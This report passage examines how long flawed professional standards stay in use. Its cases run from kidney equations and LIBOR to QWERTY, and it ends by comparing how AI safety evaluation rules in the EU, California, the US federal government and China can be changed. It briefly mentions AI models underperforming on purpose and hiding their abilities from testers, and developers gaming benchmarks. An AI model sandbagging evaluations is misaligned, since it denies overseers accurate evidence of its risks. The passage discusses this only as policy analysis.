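Clinical guidelines last about as long as reviews, but they seem less likely to go out of date in the first few years, perhaps because a single new trial rarely overturns a whole guideline. Shekelle and colleagues (2001), in *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines*, surveyed members of the panels that had written 17 American guidelines and searched for newer evidence. Seven guidelines needed a major update and six a minor one. About half were out of date within 5.8 years, but the first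 tenth took 3.6 years to become outdated. At a constant rate, that would have taken less than one year.

These figures measure the time from publication until the advice becomes wrong, which is roughly when the count for a flawed standard begins, so they cannot confirm the 23-year figure and would be a poor substitute for it. McFarlane and colleagues cite an earlier study that put the median life of a NICE guideline at 60 months. *Updated recommendations* found a median of 7.2 years between the old and new versions of nine NICE guidelines. The difference suggests a delay of about two years between becoming outdated and being replaced, which is much shorter than in most of the cases above. However, only 21 of NICE's 166 current guidelines were updates at the time, so the 7.2 years has the same bias as the 13-year median for retired standards.

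The study closest to residual use concerns scientific claims. In 1993 two large observational studies reported that people who took vitamin E had about 40% less heart disease. In January 2000 a randomised trial called HOPE found no benefit. Tatsioni, Bonitsis and Ioannidis (2007), in *Persistence of Contradicted Claims in the Literature*, read a sample of articles that cited the 1993 studies and judged whether each favoured vitamin E:

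| Year of citing article | Favourable | Equivocal | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 77.4% | 20.8% | 1.9% |
| 2001 | 57.1% | 28.6% | 14.3% |
| 2005 | 50.0% | 16.1% | 33.9% |

By this measure, use had not halved five years after the refutation, but the number of favourable articles fell faster. The researchers sampled every third citing article from 1997, every second from 2001 and all of them from 2005, so their 41, 32 and 28 favourable articles represent roughly 123, 64 and 28. Favourable citations had therefore nearly halved by 2001 and fallen by about three quarters by 2005. Papers normally lose citations as they age, but by 2006 these received 20% as many as in 1997, compared with 55% for all articles from the same journal and year.

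Most scientists apparently dropped the subject, and those who kept writing about it were slow to change their minds. The pattern was stronger for beta-carotene, which trials had shown by 1996 not to prevent cancer. Ten of the 16 articles that cited the original claim in 2006 still supported it, and nine of those ten did not mention any of the contradicting trials. A half-use date can therefore be much later when it is based on the share of users who still rely on a standard than when it is based on their number.

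### How far the answer moves

Several flaw dates are open to dispute, and each choice moves the result. The next table lists the cases with a plausible rival date:

| Standard | Date used | Earlier candidate | Later candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kilogram prototype | 1991 | 1939, first suspicion | 1999, later official call |
| Race term | 2019 | 2008, South African study | 2021, task force's report |
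| Operating leases | 1996 | 1962, Myers's study | 2005, SEC staff report |
| Value-at-risk | 1999 | 1997, magazine article | 2009, first official response |
| LIBOR | 2008 | None | 2012, Barclays's admission |
| IQ-achievement gap | 1994 | 1979, doubts about reliability | 2002, presidential commission |
| Pulse oximeters | 1990 | None | 2020, larger study |
| Cronbach's alpha | 1967 | None | 2009, Sijtsma's critique |
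| KDD Cup 99 data | 2009 | 2000, McHugh's critique | None |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2025 | None | 2026, OpenAI's audit |

The earlier date for the race term comes from *Comparison of equations for estimating glomerular filtration rate*, which found that the MDRD equation was more biased with the race term than without it in 100 Black South African kidney patients. This is weak evidence about Americans, because these patients weighed less on average than those in the MDRD study (69.5 kilograms against 79.6). Critics of the kidney reform would reject every date for the race term, since *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* denies that it was a flaw.

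| Assumption | Median of retired cases only | Kaplan-Meier median | Constant-rate median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates used above | 13 | 23 | 23.4 |
| Earlier flaw date wherever there is one | 20 | 27 | 32.9 |
| Later flaw date wherever there is one | 13 | 15 | 14.6 |
| Partial retirements counted as still in use | 13 | 28 | 38.1 |

The Kaplan-Meier median therefore ranges from 15 to 28 years. In every version it is longer than the median of the retired cases, though by only two years with the later dates.

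The cases are also not independent. One task force retired both kidney equations, in the same years and amid the same American debate about race in which players challenged the brain-test norms. Pooling all the professions assumes that their standards face similar odds of retirement, which is doubtful. *Factors Influencing the Lifetime of Telecommunication and Information Technology Standards*, a survival analysis of formal technical standards, found that survival depended on the country and on how fast the technology was developing. The four newest benchmarks barely affect the result because they left the calculation before the first retirement, so the 23-year estimate in practice describes formulas, accounting rules and similar standards.

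Which cases are included may matter more than any of this. People remember LIBOR and the kilogram because their retirements were long and public, while a committee that quietly fixes a bad formula in eighteen months leaves little to write about. Adding five such quick cases, each retired within two years, would lower the Kaplan-Meier median from 23 years to 13, but adding five untracked measures that had stayed in use for more than 28 years would raise it to 28.

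## Why does retirement take so long, and what speeds it up?

Professions spent most of the years counted above waiting for a decision, often with a better measure already available. This can happen even if nobody is stubborn or careless, because people benefit from using the same standard as their colleagues. Each of them may prefer a new standard and still refuse to switch first.

### Why nobody wants to move first

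Suppose the old standard is worth 1 to each user and the new one 1.5. Each user also gains 2 times the share of other users on the same standard, because they can compare results and trade on the same terms. If a share *s* of the others has moved, a user gets:

with the new standard: 1.5 + 2 × *s*

with the old standard: 1 + 2 × (1 − *s*)

| Share of others who have moved | Value of using the new standard | Value of using the old standard |
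|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 3 |
| 20% | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 37.5% | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 60% | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| All | 3.5 | 1 |

A user's benefit drops from 3 to 1.5 if they switch standards alone, although everyone would get 3.5 if they all switched together. Switching is better for an individual than keeping the old standard only once more than 37.5% of the others have switched. At that point, every user is worse off than before the change began.

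In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, Farrell and Saloner (1985) asked whether the benefits of compatibility can trap an industry in an inferior standard. They found that this cannot happen if all firms have the same preferences and know it. Suppose ten users decide in turn whether to move to a better standard. If nine have moved, the tenth will follow, to get 3.5 instead of 1. The ninth can foresee this and moves too, and so on back to the first.

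The trap appears when users are unsure what the others want. Suppose the first user thinks everyone will follow with probability *p* and otherwise nobody will. Moving is then worth 1.5 + 2 × *p* on average, which exceeds 3 only if *p* is above 75%. If all ten users would like to switch but each is only 70% sure the rest will follow, nobody starts. Farrell and Saloner call this "excess inertia". Users can reduce it by telling each other their plans, if they believe one another.

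Farrell and Saloner (1986) pointed out in *Installed Base and Compatibility* that when users have to switch gradually, the first to move bear most of the burden. But users who liked the old standard can also be stranded once enough others have left. This happened to some American regional banks when a rate they thought suited them less replaced LIBOR.

An authority can solve the problem by moving everyone at once. It can also end the old standard, as regulators did with LIBOR. Staying on the old standard then has no value, so users gain by switching even if no one else does. Farrell and Simcoe (2011) describe other ways to reach a common standard, including following a leader and using converters that let two standards work together. The derivatives industry used such a converter when it added a fixed amount to LIBOR's successor so that old contracts could run on the new rate.

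This model fits some cases better than others. If sharing a standard were worth only 0.2, a lone switcher would get 1.5 instead of 1.2 and would switch at once. Kidney laboratories are close to this case, because they gain little from using the same equation as each other. Most still ignored the better 2009 equation for a decade, probably because they expected the benefit to be too small to justify the work of switching.

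### Do inferior standards really lock users in?

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY typewriter keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced it to the 1870s, when the inventor Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys so that the metal arms carrying the letters would jam less often. Later machines did not have this problem, and some had a keyboard whose main row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of these machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

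David gave three causes for QWERTY's persistence. Keyboards and typists' skills had to match, each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more useful to employers, and typists could not easily unlearn what they knew. Manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, so they adapted the machines to the typists. In the 1930s August Dvorak patented a keyboard that was supposed to be much faster. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the extra speed repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

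In 1990 Liebowitz and Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* that there was virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior, and they retold the argument for a general audience in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996). The Navy had retrained 14 typists on Dvorak's keyboard, and their speed rose by 75%, compared with 28% for 18 typists given additional training on QWERTY. But the Navy measured the Dvorak group's gain from its first test to its last, and the QWERTY group's gain from the average of its first four tests to the average of its last four, which cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak held the patent on his keyboard and, according to a later investigator, ran the experiment himself.

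Earle Strong tested the Dvorak and QWERTY keyboards for the US government in the 1950s. Ten typists who switched to Dvorak needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. They then improved more slowly than ten matched typists who practised on QWERTY.

Liebowitz and Margolis thoroughly discredit the Navy study, but Strong's study was small too. They also argue that QWERTY's rivals must have had no real advantage because those rivals failed in the market. That argument assumes that markets pick the better standard, which David disputes.

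Galbraith and Kay add in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) that QWERTY suited its first machine very well. In Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, a book of 145,000 words, letters whose metal arms were side by side occur together only 146 times with QWERTY, compared with 2,358 times if the same machine had used Dvorak's layout. This is good evidence that the design was deliberate, but it cannot explain why people still use QWERTY on computers, which have no metal arms.

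Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, is a less disputed example. According to the encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence*, new railways nearly always adopted the gauge of the lines they joined, even when their engineers preferred another, and companies were reluctant to convert existing lines unless neighbouring lines changed too.

The typewriter dispute is a reason not to treat a standard's long survival as proof of lock-in. In the model, a joint switch raises each user's value from 3 to 3.5, so users are better off keeping the old standard if switching costs exceed 0.5 each. Metrologists were right not to redefine the kilogram in 2007, when the new methods still disagreed too much. Cronbach's alpha and BLEU may also be good enough for some of their uses. The delay in changing the accounting for operating leases is much harder to defend, because those leases kept about a trillion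 dollars of debt off American balance sheets.

### Other causes of delay

Users who switch can also lose the ability to compare new results with past data, as translation researchers would if they dropped BLEU. Some of the "other users" in the model are old papers, which will always contain scores from the old measure, so a new measure becomes useful for comparison only as papers using it accumulate.

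Sometimes users don't want the new standard because money depends on the old number, as with value-at-risk. Better coordination would not win over banks that face higher capital requirements under it.

Legal reliance protects the Cockcroft-Gault formula, because a pharmacist who uses a better equation has to depart from instructions that regulators approved.

The kilogram had no agreed replacement, so even authorities with full control of the definition had to wait for better instruments.

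A profession may also dispute whether the flaw matters, as American accountants did over leases in 1964.

For Cronbach's alpha, nobody is in charge, so each researcher who wants to publish has to guess what reviewers will accept.

### Does a new generation have to take over?

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth becomes accepted because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. If this applied to standards, retiring a flawed one would take about as long as a career.

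Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested the idea on 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active between 1975 and 2003. They compared these scientists' narrow fields with similar fields whose leading scientist had lived. After a death, the scientist's former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the field, and everyone else published 8.6% more. Among the most cited 1% of papers, the increase was about 38%. Most of the newcomers came from outside the field and built on newer work.

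Outsiders were apparently reluctant to challenge the eminent scientists, who do not seem to have kept them away by controlling grants or journals. Outsiders entered a field less often if the scientist's collaborators held influential positions. But Azoulay and colleagues measured who published in a field, and did not record whether anyone gave up a flawed method. The newcomers' total output did not rise, so they were moving from other topics. The study covers only the life sciences and draws no policy conclusions.

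Direct tests have given little support to Planck's claim about age. Azoulay and colleagues cite several earlier studies that found little sign that older scientists accept new theories more slowly than younger ones. Bao, Lu and Li (2025) report in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* that senior geologists accepted plate tectonics faster than their juniors.

Bao and colleagues followed more than 5,000 machine learning researchers through the shift to deep learning, which began with a breakthrough in image recognition in 2012. Researchers who had been successful before the shift adapted more slowly, and those who kept to their old topics had less impact afterwards. Newcomers could therefore gain ground without waiting for established researchers to die. *The Longevity of Innovation* (2026) reports that scientists who keep moving between fields stay innovative throughout their careers,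 while specialists become less so, which suggests that specialisation may matter more than age.

The standards in this comparison give little support to Planck's claim that new ideas win because their opponents eventually die. All nine retirements took 28 years or less, which is shorter than most careers, and Cronbach's alpha is still in use 25 years after his death. A measure may remain in use even when a field's methods and people change. Translation researchers took up deep learning within a few years but kept scoring their new systems with BLEU.

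### Is publishing the evidence enough?

Niven, Mrklas and colleagues (2015), in *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices*, reviewed 109 publications on how medicine gives up practices that do not work or cause harm. Of these, 39 measured what happened to use:

| What followed the evidence | Studies | Studies in which use fell |
|---|---|---|
| Active intervention, such as withdrawing a drug or training doctors | 13 | 13 (100%) |
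| Publication alone | 26 | 23 (88%) |

Niven and colleagues conclude that active intervention was associated with the greatest likelihood of success, but the difference is small. Only three of the 39 studies found no fall in use. All three were in the group without an active intervention, which would happen by chance about 28% of the time. Nine of the 13 interventions were withdrawals of a drug from the market, after which use falls almost automatically, and seven of those nine studies concerned the same drug, the painkiller rofecoxib. The review also counts any fall in use as a success, however small.

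In the review, publishing evidence of harm was enough to change practice in some cases but not others. Use of hormone therapy after the menopause fell quickly once a large trial had found harm. Reports of harm from the slimming drug fenfluramine did not change prescribing before the drug left the market. The strongest warning that American regulators put on medicines had no effect on use of the stomach drug cisapride. Reminders of NICE's "do not do" advice did not change practice either.

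Use of harmful practices fell in 25 of 27 studies, and use of ineffective practices fell in 9 of 11. Evidence of harm may therefore be more persuasive than evidence of ineffectiveness, but the difference is small.

Almost all the practices in the review were treatments, so it offers limited evidence about measurement standards. The one exception was the pulmonary artery catheter, a tube that doctors pass through the heart to measure pressure and blood flow. Its use began to fall after a large observational study, before any randomised trial. A doctor can stop using it without affecting anyone else's measurements, but a bank or laboratory that drops a shared standard usually has to adopt another.

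### What set off each retirement

Five possible triggers recur in the cases. The table shows which of them applied to the nine retired standards and to the five that have stayed in use for at least 17 years. It omits the four recent benchmarks, whose flaws have been known for two years or less. A replacement counts as ready if a usable one existed within three years of the flaw date. An end date counts if someone announced in advance a day after which users could no longer rely on the old standard. "In part" means the trigger applied only to some users, or the replacement kept part of the flaw.

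| Standard | Years | Public harm or scandal | Lawsuit or legislation | Ready replacement | Decision by one authority | Announced end date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race term in kidney equations | 3 | Yes | No | Yes | In part | In part |
| Loan losses | 11 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| IQ-achievement gap, as a requirement | 12 | No | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No |
| MDRD kidney equation | 13 | Yes | No | Yes | In part | In part |
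| LIBOR | 13 | Yes | Only after the decision | No | Yes | Yes |
| Race norms in the NFL scheme | 20 | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No |
| Operating leases | 23 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Value-at-risk | 25 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Kilogram prototype | 28 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| KDD Cup 99 data | 17+ | No | No | In part | No | No |
| Cockcroft-Gault formula | 20+ | No | No | Yes | No | No |
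| BLEU | 20+ | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Pulse oximeters | 36+ | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Cronbach's alpha | 59+ | No | No | Yes | No | No |

Public harm or scandal best separates the retired standards from those still in use. It preceded seven of the nine retirements but is present in only one of the five standards still in use. If the "retired" and "in use" labels were shuffled at random among the fourteen standards, a gap at least this wide would appear about 6% of the time. A ready replacement does not seem to help much by itself. The four retired standards that had one took between 3 and 25 years to retire, and three of the five still in use have had one all along.

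Much of the delay before a decision was a wait for some outside event:

| Standard | Event that prompted action | Years from flaw date to event | Years from event to decision | Years from decision to effective date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race term | Public campaign, 2019 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| MDRD equation | Same campaign, 2019 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Loan losses | Financial crisis and G20 request, 2009 | 0 | 7 | 4 |
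| IQ-achievement gap | Presidential commission, 2002 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| LIBOR | Barclays's admission, 2012 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Race norms | Players' lawsuit, 2020 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| Operating leases | Enron scandal and Sarbanes-Oxley Act, 2002 | 6 | 14 | 3 |
| Value-at-risk | Financial crisis, 2008 | 9 | 8 | 8 |

For these eight standards, the event took an average of seven years to occur, the decision came five years later, and it took effect three years after that. The kilogram had no such event. Decisions came within two years when a court, Congress or a task force mainly had to drop something, such as a race adjustment or a federal requirement. They took five to fourteen years when someone had to write a new standard or, with LIBOR, first tried to repair the old one.

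An announced end date cannot speed up the decision to retire a standard, but it seems to reduce use afterwards. In the four cases that had one, use of the old standard fell by half within about two years of the effective date. School districts had no end date, and most were still using the IQ gap thirteen years after the federal requirement ended. The NFL scheme did not need an announced date because it did all the scoring itself.

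These comparisons can suggest an effect but not establish one, because there are few cases. Five yes-or-no triggers allow 32 combinations, more than twice the number of standards in the table. The cases also overlap, since one financial crisis prompted action on both loan losses and value-at-risk. Some of the coding is debatable. Part of the apparent effect of scandals may also arise because they make a retirement more likely to be remembered.

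## Which AI safety evaluations are written into rules, and who can change them?

Few laws name a particular AI safety evaluation, meaning a test of whether a model has dangerous abilities, behaves harmfully or resists misuse. Most lawmakers specify who has to test, usually by setting a threshold for the computation used in training, and let the company that built the model choose the test. China comes closest to prescribing the test itself, with set numbers of questions and pass marks. How quickly a flawed requirement can be corrected depends on whether it is in a statute, an official code, a technical standard or a company's own document.

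### The European threshold

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models (such as those behind chatbots) pose a "systemic risk". These companies must test their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong in this group if its training took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations. The threshold uses compute as a stand-in for risk, much as the kidney equations used race as a stand-in for muscle.

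A model can also qualify based on "indicators and benchmarks", but the article does not name any. The Commission, the EU's executive, can designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its number of users and its access to tools.

The threshold is still 10^25 in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which includes all amendments up to 27 July 2026. The Act's preamble, on the Commission's *Recital 111* page, describes this as an "initial threshold" that should be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve and supplemented with benchmarks.

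The European Commission can change the number itself through a delegated act, a legal text that adjusts details of a law without a full legislative procedure. According to the Commission's *Article 97* page, it must first consult experts from the member states. It also normally publishes a draft for four weeks of public comment. After the Commission adopts the act, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. The act takes effect sooner if both agree early not to object. A realistic minimum for the whole process is about six months, with two for drafting and consultation, three for objections and one for translation and publication.

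The Commission can use the same procedure to add benchmarks to Article 51, so it could write a named test into EU law in about half a year and would need about as long to remove it.

So far the delay has come before any of these steps. In February 2026 the Commission drew up an internal list of priorities for the year. The list included a review of the compute threshold, according to LexisNexis (*EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026), but the Commission had moved the criteria for designating individual models down the list, according to Bertuzzi (*EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, 2026). By April, experts and national governments had urged an update to the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to one (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

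### Arguments about compute thresholds

The independent experts the Commission appointed to lead work on the safety part of its code of practice published their criticism of the threshold in July 2025. Their statement appears with the code's text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They had written the chapter on the assumption that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. The threshold covered a handful of models when lawmakers agreed on it, but the experts cited estimates that hundreds would exceed it within a few years. If their statement marks when the flaw became known, the threshold has stayed in use for about 17 months since then, and nobody has decided to replace it.

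Critics also object that computation is a poor measure of what a model can do, because developers keep finding ways to get more from less. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two thirds each year, while the largest training runs grow fourfold each year. (These are close to rates that Epoch AI estimated in 2024.) After three years:

computation needed to match a model that took 10^25: 10^25 ÷ 3³ = 3.7 × 10^23

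computation used for the largest models: 10^25 × 4³ = 6.4 × 10^26

By the end of this period, the most advanced models use 64 times as much computation as the threshold, so it is too low to single them out. A model as capable as those the threshold was meant to cover needs only a twenty-seventh as much computation as the threshold, so it is not covered. Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on the law's purpose. The AI Act defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models, which is a reason to raise it. But if a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is equally dangerous in any year, the threshold should come down.

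Defenders reply that a rough measure may be good enough because the threshold only determines who must test, not whether a model is safe. Before training starts, a company knows roughly how much computation it will use, but there is no model yet to run a benchmark on. Computation is also harder to manipulate than a test score, since a developer can train a model on the test questions or make it underperform on purpose.

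The European rules also let companies and the Commission correct some of the threshold's errors. A company whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model's abilities do not present a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as presenting a systemic risk. It could also adjust the threshold or add others, according to its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

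Staff must make these corrections one model at a time. If hundreds of models cross the threshold, handling the exceptions could take more work than updating it. The July 2025 statement therefore called for a fast procedure for contesting the presumption, thresholds based on models' abilities, and a published promise to enforce the duties only against frontier models.

### How fast lawmakers have amended the Act

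Anything that the Commission cannot change by delegated act requires new legislation. The first large amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, shows how quickly that can happen:

| Step | Date | Days since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Commission publishes its proposal | 19 November 2025 | 0 |
| Parliament votes | 16 June 2026 | 209 |
| Date of the final regulation | 8 July 2026 | 231 |
| Publication in the EU's Official Journal | 24 July 2026 | 247 |
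| Entry into force | 27 July 2026 | 250 |

The original Act took more than three years, from April 2021 to August 2024. The Omnibus was faster partly because Parliament needed only one vote, on a text it had already agreed with the Council (Council of the EU, 2026). Lawmakers also had a deadline, because duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, would otherwise have started on 2 August 2026, six days after the amendment took effect.

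The amendment postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028 and banned AI apps that create fake nude images, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026). *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU mainly gained time. Postponing a duty is easier than agreeing on a better one, so the EU probably can't amend the Act in much less than eight months. Lawmakers did not change Article 51.

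### The code of practice

The AI Act requires tests of the riskiest models to reflect "the state of the art" but doesn't describe such a test. The details are in a code of practice that the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the large Chinese developers are not on the list. A company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies with the Act, and can expect more requests for information.

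The safety chapter always covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each one, a signatory must carry out model evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art". The chapter's example methods include question sets, attempts to break the model's safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps a novice, but it doesn't require any particular one.

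The chapter is more specific about how to test. A signatory must try as hard to bring out a dangerous ability as a criminal would, and must guard against models that hide what they can do. Testers need enough time, and the chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most risks. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the signatory has searched for qualified ones and found none.

Benchmark scores can affect a signatory's duties in one place. A signatory does not need outside evaluators for a given risk if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a model that has already been through the process. The new model must score no higher than the older one, or only negligibly higher, on benchmarks of general ability and of abilities related to that risk, and it must pose no new danger that the signatory can foresee. A flawed benchmark could therefore help excuse a model from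 outside testing. If the older model turns out not to be a sound reference, the signatory has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped.

The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees these models, will review the code at least every two years, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, so the first review is due by July 2027. The office then invites the signatories to sign any new text. A company can decline, and can withdraw from the code at any time. The first version took nine months to write. A narrow correction would take less time, perhaps four months if the signatories agreed with it.

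The experts who led the drafting also wanted an emergency procedure for changing the code immediately in rare cases. The Commission has said only that it may propose a streamlined process. Meanwhile, the AI Office can issue guidance on what the code's terms mean, which is the quickest official way to tell companies that a test is no longer good enough. The office also chairs a taskforce of signatories that discusses how to apply the code. In April 2026 the taskforce considered how companies should forecast when their models will reach a higher level of risk, according to Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks*.

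Article 56 of the Act also allows the Commission to give a code "general validity" throughout the EU, with the approval of a committee of national officials. That would extend the code to companies that have not signed it, but each later correction would probably need the committee's approval too.

### Technical standards

The code is meant to fill the gap until European standards bodies write formal technical standards for general-purpose models. *An introduction to Codes of Practice for the AI Act* gave their expected date as August 2027 or later. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the law.

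The standards bodies write drafts by consensus among national delegations, then put them out for public comment and usually hold a formal vote. In 2023 the Commission asked them for standards on high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed the deadline, which was the Commission's main reason for proposing to postpone the high-risk duties. Correcting an existing standard would involve similar steps on a shorter text, and finishing in two years would be quick.

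### The American laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and report on those assessments when they release a new model, but the law does not name a test or set a pass mark.

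Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that regulating too early may entrench policies that do not work, while waiting exposes the public to serious harm. California therefore lets companies design their own practices, but requires them to disclose the evidence and gives public bodies the power to check it. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

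Only the legislature can change California's threshold. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update SB 53's definitions, including that of a frontier model, but any update requires a new bill and the governor's signature. SB 53 took about nine months from introduction to signature and another three to take effect. If the department identified a fault in January 2027, it would probably stay in the law until January 2028, unless two thirds of both houses voted to make the change immediate.

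The federal government relies on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary, according to "What's In A Name? Executive Order Directs Agencies To Say 'Super Intelligence'..." by the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (Reuters, December 2026). The White House and the companies could revise these standards in weeks, and a company could stop following them without breaking a law.

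### Company frameworks

Both the European code and the California law rely on documents that companies write for themselves. These frameworks typically list the dangers a company watches for, the test results that would show a model has reached a dangerous level, and the safeguards the company will then add. A particular test is therefore more likely to appear in a framework or in the report on a new model than in a law.

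A company can replace a test in its own safety framework without anyone's permission. Under the European code, it must record what it changed and why, add a version number and a date, and give the AI Office the new framework within five business days of confirming it. It must also reassess the framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. In California, a large developer must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days, and must review its framework at least once a year.

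A company can drop a flawed test within days, far faster than any profession in this comparison, but it can drop a sound one just as easily. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI revised its framework and stopped tracking persuasion as a separate risk category. The European code, published three months later, requires every signatory to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. OpenAI has signed the code, so it must assess this risk in Europe, but it still chooses the test.

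### China's pass marks

In China, a company must pass a security assessment before it offers a generative AI service to the public. The national cybersecurity standards committee set out how to do this in February 2024, in a document called TC260-003. It lists 31 risks in five groups, from content that violates "core socialist values" to discrimination and breaches of privacy. The company writes its own questions, but the document fixes how many it needs and how well the model must do:

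| Test | Minimum number of questions in the bank | Minimum sample to put to the model | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the content acceptable? | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Does the model refuse when it should? | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Does the model answer when it should? | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

A model that refuses everything would pass one of the last two tests and fail the other. The samples are large enough to detect most failures. A model that refuses only 93% of the questions it should refuse has about a one in ten chance of passing on 300 questions, and one that refuses 90% has a chance well under 1%. However, the percentages don't measure the quality of the questions. A company that writes easy questions will get a high score, and an official checking only the percentages would not notice.

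The committee published a draft of TC260-003 in October 2023 and the final version less than five months later. Turning it into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took longer. The draft came out in May 2024 and the final text in April 2025, and the standard took effect in November 2025, almost 18 months after the draft. It is formally a recommended standard, but companies that want approval have good reason to follow it.

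By July 2026 a research centre under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology was recruiting companies and experts to build a new safety benchmark. The centre said existing frameworks could not meet complex safety needs, as Chen reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026). The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same totals as TC260-003, so it may reuse that list. It will add automated stress tests and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. A different body wrote the existing standard, and companies may have to satisfy both the standard and the new benchmark.

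### A named test or the state of the art

A rule that names a test is easy to enforce, because an official can check whether the company ran it and what the score was. But the rule can go out of date quickly. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified after 18 months, about as long as China needed to issue its national standard. If a law had required that benchmark, companies would have had to keep reporting scores they knew were misleading until someone amended the law.

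A duty to use the state of the art avoids this, because the state of the art changes as research advances. The European code defines the term as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Suppose a company tests for biological risks with an old set of multiple-choice questions. If the law had named those questions, a good score would satisfy it. Under the code, the AI Office could object, but it would have to show that a better method existed and that the company should have used it. Experts often disagree about that. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the Commission's research centre, reviews about 110 publications that criticise benchmarks and reports serious doubts even about well-known ones.

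Enforcing such a duty takes skilled people. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). But its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026), and the experts who led the work on the code had asked for 100. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

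An open-ended duty also provides no way to retire a bad test. A company can keep using one until the AI Office objects, and other companies may not hear about the objection. The AI Office could solve this by publishing a list of tests it no longer accepts, as San Joaquin and colleagues proposed for tests of dangerous abilities. It could update the list as guidance, without amending the Act or the code.

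The times in this table run from the first formal step to the day the change takes effect, so they exclude the wait for someone to act. The times for delegated acts, guidance, and revisions of the code and of technical standards are estimates.

| Instrument | What it fixes | Who can change it | Main steps | Shortest realistic time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duty to test, with state-of-the-art methods | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | Negotiation, votes, publication | 8 months |
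| EU compute threshold | 10^25 operations | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Expert consultation, adoption, three months for objections | 6 months |
| EU code of practice | How to test, but not which tests | AI Office, with the signatories | Review, new text, signing | 4 months |
| AI Office guidance | Meaning of the code's terms | AI Office | Drafting, publication | 1 to 2 months |
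| European technical standards | Detailed methods, still in preparation | European standards bodies | Drafting, public comment, vote | 2 years |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations, duty to publish a framework | State legislature and governor | Bill, signature, start on 1 January | 12 months, or a few months with a two-thirds vote |
| New York and Illinois laws | Duties similar to California's | State legislatures and governors | Bill, signature | Several months to a year |
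| White House Accord | Internal controls, with standards due in January 2027 | White House and the companies | New agreement | Weeks |
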